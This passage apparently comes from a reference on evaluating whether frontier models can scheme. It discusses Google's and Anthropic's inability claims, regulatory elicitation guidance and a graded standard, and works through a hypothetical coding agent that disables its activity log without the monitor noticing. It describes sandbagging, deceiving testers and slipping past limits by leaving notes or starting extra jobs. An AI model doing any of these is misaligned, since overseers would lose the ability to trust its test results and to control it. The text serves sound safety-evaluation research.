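The published results do not show whether the improvement came from the model or from the elicitation. Google based Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, but tested the new version in Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for reasoning. If Gemini 3 Pro could have solved the same challenges in that mode, the November scores were too low. If it could not, the ability developed within three months, less than the four months Google had expected its original case to hold. Testing both models in both modes would have distinguished these explanations. Google did test hacking with and without Deep Think, and found no sign that the mode increased ability, even at high levels of computation.

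The word "inconsistent" also matters because Google's hacking tests count a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. If Google applied that rule to situational awareness, a model that solved a challenge in 30% of attempts would have about a 97% chance of passing it within ten attempts. Requiring consistency makes sense when a single failure would expose the model, but less sense when the model is only looking for a setting, since it can often look again without anyone objecting.

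If Google means that results varied between runs of the same task, that variation is one of METR's red flags for poor elicitation. The testers should then find out why some runs failed before counting those failures as evidence that the model can't scheme.

Readers cannot check any of this, because the card gives neither the total number of challenges solved nor the number that would trigger an alert. thezvi complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run its safety tests but published only a quick summary.

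### Google's tracked level for stealth

On 17 April 2026, Google changed the rules for making these claims. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduces "tracked capability levels" for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One of them covers stealth and situational awareness, and its definition is worded almost identically to that of the first instrumental-reasoning level, which Google had previously classed as critical.

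The old level was exploratory and, unlike the new one, had no explicit criteria for accepting risk. Google considers the risk from a model below the new level acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" for serious harm. If a model reaches the level, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company. Google can then accept the risk if safeguards such as monitoring have reduced it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

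So Google still relies on inability arguments for models below the level and on other arguments for models above it. Under-elicitation can delay the switch. If tests put a model just below the level when it is really above it, Google may not do the assessment that would have shown whether the model needed closer monitoring. It might still apply some safeguards, since it says it sometimes does so before a model reaches a level.

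The new version also provides less formal warning than before, because it defines alert thresholds only for critical levels. It states that tests will assess how close a model is to a tracked level, but it does not require an alert threshold below that level. Google also requires a safety case only for critical levels. The new version no longer includes the second instrumental-reasoning level, which covered models that might undermine human control even under monitoring.

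The framework covers elicitation only briefly. Google seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests. "Other augmentations" could include fine-tuning, but the framework doesn't require it. The stated aim is to assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. In Clymer's terms, this is human-bounding elicitation, which is not enough to support a claim about scheming.

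Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than its own testers do, so its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than Google itself. This exception is sensible because Google uses AI research skills every day, and its researchers are constantly looking for ways to get more out of the model. The same reasoning would not apply to stealth, which few of those researchers have any reason to elicit.

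In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page listed one full safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro, which predates the tracked level. It is therefore not yet clear how strictly Google will apply its new elicitation language to stealth.

### Anthropic's caveat

Anthropic had combined several arguments before Google changed its framework. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* is that its models had weak deception abilities on complex tasks. The evidence came from three sets of sabotage tests, and Anthropic added a caveat under a separate heading: "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." This admission is more direct than Google's list of possible errors because it concerns the quality of work Anthropic had already done.

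Anthropic next claimed that the models lacked consistent dangerous goals. It supported this with an audit of the models' alignment and also pointed to monitoring and related safeguards. It then went through specific ways a model might cause a catastrophe, such as sandbagging on a large amount of safety research.

A weak claim that a model is unable to scheme matters less if the developer also has other arguments for safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model can scheme, a 1% chance that it would if it could, and a 10% chance that scheming would lead to disaster. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.01%. If poor elicitation hid the ability and the model can certainly scheme, the risk rises tenfold to 0.1%, which is still small. Without evidence about the other two factors, the developer's low estimate would depend entirely on the model being unable to scheme.

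But the same mistake can affect more than one factor, because a model that is better at deception than its tests suggest may also have deceived the people who audited its goals. Anthropic considered this possibility for both claims. In its discussion of dangerous goals, it listed the models' limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation as the first consideration. Others included trials with model organisms and evidence from training methods.

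Anthropic's argument about goals therefore depended partly on another inability claim, that the models could not reason well about being tested. If that was true, their good behaviour in the audit was probably genuine. This assumption was safer in 2025 than it is now that frontier models recognise many tests. A developer making the same argument today would need to show how hard it had tried to elicit a model's ability to reason about evaluations, and would face the same problems as in any other test of situational awareness.

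Outside review has helped expose such dependencies. METR questioned the evidence against sandbagging in the 2025 report and reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The reviewers of Google's case had much less contact with the developer and had to guess at basic facts such as what the system included. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends, among other things, that developers publish their prompts, scaffolds and success thresholds, and state which measures against sandbagging they did not use. Gemini 3 Pro's report includes some of this information, and the card for its successor includes hardly any.

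### From inability to safeguards

Google and Anthropic both still make inability claims, but they rely on them in different ways. Google's argument about misalignment rested mainly on inability in May 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. Since April 2026, its framework has also allowed it to rely on safeguards or good propensities once a model reaches the tracked level. Anthropic was already using inability as one claim among several in 2025. METR moved in the same direction in 2026, when it began to favour regular assessments of a whole company over tests of a single model at release.

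Even Google's original case relied partly on human oversight. The level of stealth it treated as dangerous depended on how well people would oversee the model, so the same test score would offer less protection if oversight were weaker. Some of the reviewers were unsure whether to call the case an inability argument or a control argument.

The newer arguments also depend on elicitation. When Google assesses safeguards for a model above the tracked level, it may rely on tests suggesting that the model is very unlikely to get around them, which is again a claim about what the model cannot do. If the model did not try hard in those tests, or the testers did not give it the tools it will have when deployed, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

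This claim is still easier to test than a general inability to scheme, because the developer only has to examine particular safeguards in a particular deployment. It can also use skilled people or a different model as the attacker. In one such test, a METR researcher played a misbehaving model inside Anthropic. The model might still find an attack that the person missed, which matters more as models become better than people at the relevant work.

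## How much elicitation an inability claim must show

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each stealth task. Whether that is enough depends on what a developer wants to claim. If a model fails every time, the developer can fairly say that this setup did not produce the behaviour, but the developer needs far more evidence to say that the model could not hide its actions from the people who oversee it.

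### What the required effort depends on

A stronger inability claim covers more setups, so it takes more elicitation to support. The amount needed also depends on how the model will be deployed. A model behind one fixed prompt will rarely encounter conditions that the testers didn't try, but the users of a long-running agent, and the agent itself, in effect continue the elicitation after the testers stop.

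The developer must also consider how likely the model is to withhold the ability. A careful prompt may be enough for a model that can't recognise a test and has shown no tendency to deceive. If the model recognises most tests and has deceived people before, the developer needs methods that work without its cooperation.

### What existing rules ask for

The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist for its researchers. Before an experiment, they establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They guard against test material leaking into the data they tune on. They fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. Afterwards they report both positive and negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that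 are still evolving.

The institute uses these experiments to represent malicious people with varying technical skill, expertise and computing power. Its summary of the checklist does not mention models that hold back.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, goes further. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and the Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate for its purpose.

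Companies that sign commit to at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. Their techniques must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The code suggests adapting scaffolds, tools and computing budgets, as well as prompt engineering and fine-tuning. It then sets two minimums:

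- The testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.
- The test must match the expected use of the model, including its scaffold and tools. This covers products the company is planning or considering, and known uses of similar models that it can't exclude.

Under the code, testers should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and access to its internal activity where appropriate. They should have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies must also bring in independent testers, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified.

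#### Guidance from 2026

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more practical advice for outside testers. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The Network advises testers to divide their tasks into three separate sets, with two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. It counts tuning on the tasks reserved for the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks testers to record every change, the reason for it and its effect.

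These proportions are hard to apply to scheming because there are so few tests. A developer with 11 situational-awareness tasks, the number Google used, would have only two or three left for the final score. If most of the tasks followed one pattern, the final tasks would probably repeat a trick the testers had already tuned for. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

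The document leaves out tests of agents, tests of propensity and the interpretation of results, which matter most for a claim about scheming. It draws on a draft of voluntary US guidance that NIST opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That draft covers agents, but only on automated benchmarks.

#### What rules written for misuse leave out

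Most of this guidance assumes that the danger comes from a person using the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies partly on whether their elicitation matches the efforts of potential threat actors. One company listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but scored only 50% on this criterion because it had not justified these methods with evidence or linked them to what attackers might do. That criticism is fair, but a company could fully meet the criterion without considering that a model might withhold its ability. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, covers only hacking.

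Scheming falls within the EU code. Loss of control is one of the code's four specified risks, and its list of risky abilities includes evading human oversight and knowing when an evaluation is under way. But the first minimum gives developers little guidance on scheming, because a scheming scenario may involve no misuse actor for the testers to match. The remaining duties are to match the expected use and, more generally, to minimise deception. The code suggests that developers measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight, but not that they show their methods can recover a hidden ability.

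Developers' reports may be similarly uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported with the code's elicitation provisions. The paper's examples of adjusted computing budgets for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Why testers need an advantage

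Users can keep trying things with a model for as long as it stays on sale, long after the few weeks testers have with it. Suppose 20 testers each work 20 eight-hour days, or 3,200 hours. If a million users spend one hour each, they put in more than 300 times as much. Few of those users will attempt anything dangerous, but for the testers' failure to support an inability claim, the testers still need some advantage over later users besides effort.

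The usual advantages testers can have over users are a model without refusals, permission to fine-tune it, and the developer's knowledge of what works. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for all of these. AISI's testers want to switch safeguards on and off, and to talk regularly with the developer's staff who have the most experience testing the model. If testers with this access can't bring out an ability, users without it will probably fail too. But a failure by testers who had only the access that customers get is weak evidence about what a million customers will find.

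In tests of scheming ability, the testers need to give the model the advantage. They can describe the monitor to it, let it practise against a copy, tell it after each attempt whether anyone noticed, and let it continue after being caught. If the model still fails with this help, it is less likely to succeed without it. A success is harder to interpret, because the model may have needed the help. The testers can then remove one form of help at a time to see which ones mattered.

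This approach has limits. In a test of situational awareness, testers can give the model more time and better tools, but they can't tell it the fact it is supposed to discover. They would also struggle to reproduce the months of notes or thousands of parallel copies that a large deployment might provide. And no amount of help will show what a model can do if it isn't trying.

### A graded standard

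The table below lists five grades of inability claim. Each grade also requires the evidence for all the grades listed above it. The table is this reference's own synthesis, and no institute or developer has adopted it.

| Grade | What the developer can claim | Evidence added | Source of each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This setup did not produce the behaviour | Exact model version and full test settings | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
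| 2 | Careful prompting did not produce it in a setup like the deployment | Scaffold parity; a score-against-budget curve that has levelled off | European Commission (parity); McFadyen and colleagues (curve) |
| 3 | Training did not bring it out | Fine-tuning, scored on held-out tasks | Clymer |
| 4 | Methods that recover hidden abilities did not bring it out | A trial on locked models; an independent team's attempt to beat the score | METR (both) |
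| 5 | This model cannot do it in this deployment | A safety margin; an expiry date | METR (margin); AISI (reasons to retest) |

Grade 1 is modest, but many published claims may not deserve a higher grade. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't describe the elicitation is only about one test configuration.

At grade 2, scaffold parity means that the test gives the model at least the tools, memory and reasoning it will have in deployment. Testers could plot the score against the days they spent improving the agent, as well as against tokens. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much further engineering would improve the result.

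Grade 4 matters most when the model might withhold ability. A developer that hasn't tried its elicitation methods on a locked model, as METR (2024) suggested, has little idea how much hidden ability those methods would miss. For a claim that a model is unable to scheme, the locked ability should be stealth or situational awareness.

The first four claims describe what happened in tests. The fifth is a prediction, so it needs a margin for ability the tests missed and a date after which the developer must test again. A developer that relies mainly on monitoring might need only grade 2, but one whose whole case for safety depends on the model being unable to scheme needs grade 5.

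### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to claim that its coding agent can't switch off its own activity log without the company's monitor noticing. Its security staff judge that the agent would be dangerous if it succeeded at 40% of such tasks. The testers write 400 tasks in eight families. They tune their elicitation using only 300 of them and score the agent on the other 100, running each ten times. With careful prompting, the agent scores 12%.

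The developer chooses its margin in advance. It allows 10 points because 100 tasks are a small sample. It adds another 6 because later elicitation raised its earlier models' scores by up to 6 points within three months of release. The claim therefore fails if the score reaches 24%.

The testers then add the evidence in order:

1. **Model version.** The 12% came from an earlier version of the model. The version due for release scores 14%.
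2. **Scaffold parity.** At work, the agent keeps its notes and private reasoning between sessions, but the test scaffold discarded them. Restoring them raises the score to 21%.
3. **Budget curve.** The testers raise the limit from 2 million to 16 million tokens, and the score reaches 27%. Only 2 of the 1,000 runs first succeed in the second half of this budget, so the curve is nearly flat.
4. **Fine-tuning.** They train the agent on six families and test it on the other two, rotating until they have held out every family. The score rises to 34%. A weaker model gains only one point from the same training, which suggests that the training taught little.
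5. **Locked models.** They lock an older model that can do these tasks. It scores 10% when locked and 60% with the password, and the same training brings it to 50%, which is 80% of the hidden gap. If training also recovered 80% of what the new agent was hiding, the agent's true score is 27 + 7/0.8, or about 36%.
6. **Independent team.** An outside team spends 20 business days trying to beat the score and reaches 36% before any correction. The same correction gives 27 + 9/0.8, or about 38%.

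| Evidence so far | Estimated score | With 16-point margin | Below 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful prompting | 12% | 28% | Yes |
| Release version | 14% | 30% | Yes |
| Deployment scaffold | 21% | 37% | Yes |
| Larger token budget | 27% | 43% | No |
| Fine-tuning | 34% | 50% | No |
| Correction from locked models | 36% | 52% | No |
| Independent team | 38% | 54% | No |

The claim would hold at every step if not for the margin, which makes it fail as soon as the testers raise the token budget, before anyone has trained the model.

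The developer could narrow the deployment and try again. Suppose it deletes the agent's notes and private reasoning after each session and limits each job to 2 million tokens. Under these limits, the agent scores 14% with prompting and 20% after training and another outside attempt. The correction raises the 20% to 14 + 6/0.8 = 21.5%, and the margin brings it to 37.5%, so the claim now holds by 2.5 points.

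An inability claim that relies on limits placed on the agent is sound only if the agent can't get around them. If the agent can leave notes for itself in the code it is editing, or start a second job to continue the first, it may regain much of the ability that the limits were meant to remove.

The claim expires after three months because the margin allows for only three months of better elicitation. Some changes should end it sooner. AISI recommends retesting after significant changes to the system, such as new tools, a longer context window or a new way for customers to fine-tune the model, and after outsiders release new agent frameworks or find new ways around safeguards.

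### Whether the standard costs too much

A developer might object that it can't do all this for every release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that evaluations vary greatly in cost and strength of evidence, and that developers choose methods partly according to their resources. The international guidance doesn't specify which steps testers with little money should prioritize.

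The test runs may be affordable. AISI's long hacking runs cost $10 each on average, and at that price the six rounds of 1,000 runs in the invented case would cost about $60,000. Staff time would probably cost more. An outside team of five would need a combined 100 working days, and someone would still have to write the 400 tasks, train the agent and build the locked models.

But a developer can do the cheap steps first and stop as soon as the claim fails. In the invented case, it could have stopped after raising the token budget, without paying for fine-tuning, locked models or the outside team. It can also begin with an easier version of the test. If the agent tries to switch off an unmonitored log and can't, it is unlikely to succeed when the log is monitored. Locked models may also be reusable for later releases if the training methods haven't changed much.

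The EU code allows another, riskier shortcut. A company can skip some of the work if its new model is similar to one already judged safe and scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks. The company must also know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk, and must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for uncertainty. But if the new model underperforms on those benchmarks, the company could end up skipping the evaluation meant to detect the underperformance.

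If meeting the full standard remains too expensive, the developer can make a lower-grade claim and rely more on monitoring, since the expense doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

### Whether passing could give false confidence

A developer could meet every requirement and still make a false inability claim. The correction in the invented case assumes that the agent withholds its ability in much the same way as the locked model. On the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability. At that rate instead of 80%, the estimate for the narrowed deployment would be 14 + 6/0.19, or about 46%, over the threshold even without a margin. If the agent resisted training completely, training wouldn't change its score, so the formula would add no correction.

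A developer could also keep revising the deployment until a version passes. If each of five unsafe versions has an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. The narrowed claim needs 100 new scoring tasks because the developer chose its limits after seeing results on the old ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice for testers to agree on their approach before they collect data. It would also help if the outside team built the locked models, since a developer could otherwise choose locks that its own methods easily remove.

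These precautions leave some assumptions untested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including adequate elicitation. They think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well. In the invented case, the developer would have to defend the 40% threshold, the range of its tasks and its assumption that the agent is no harder to unlock than the locked model. It couldn't defend the last assumption just by pointing out that the agent never mentioned being tested, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Without better evidence, the developer should stop at grade 4, which only reports what the testers found, and rely on other safeguards for the rest of its case.
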